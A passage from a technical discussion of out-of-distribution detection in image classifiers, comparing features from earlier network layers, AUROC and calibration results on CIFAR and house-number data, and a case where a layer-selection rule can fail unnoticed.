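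The experiment does not prove that the last layers had destroyed this information, because the skip connection changed the layer, the number of dimensions and the scaling of the features at the same time. A density may simply fit the projected features better than the original final features. Applying the same projection to the final layer would distinguish between the two explanations.

Ray's detector, tested on photographs, joins features from the second and fourth of the four stages of a ResNet-18. Using only the fourth stage lowered the average AUROC from 0.9366 to 0.9270, with centre loss in both cases. The drop was concentrated on house numbers, where AUROC fell from 0.9163 to 0.8988. On CIFAR-100, it barely changed, from 0.8955 with both stages to 0.8967 with the fourth alone. These are single runs, but they suggest that earlier layers help more when OOD images differ in texture and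 style than when they show new objects in similar photographs.

Jimenez and Katzfuss also tested a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, but did not test it on unfamiliar images. The skip connection reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 2.3 to 0.5 percentage points, while spectral normalization reduced it only to 2.2. Accuracy was 95.8% with the skip connection and 96.0% for the other two networks. The new linear classifier may account for the better confidence estimates, since neither of the other networks had one.

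Given these results, it is reasonable to try an earlier layer of an already trained classifier before retraining it with spectral normalization. Fitting the new output layer takes a few passes through the training data, and choosing the layer requires no OOD examples. But the direct evidence for OOD detection comes from a single pair of easy datasets, on which one of the two networks already performed well without the change.

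The selection rule can also fail undetected. In the two-variable example, a layer that computes only x1 has a variance ratio of 0.36 and predicts the label as well as any layer could, so it passes both tests despite having lost x2. If an earlier layer retains x2 but is slightly less accurate on the validation data, the rule will select the layer that lost it. A designer who knows which input changes should matter can check for this by making such a change to a few familiar inputs and measuring how far the features move at each layer.
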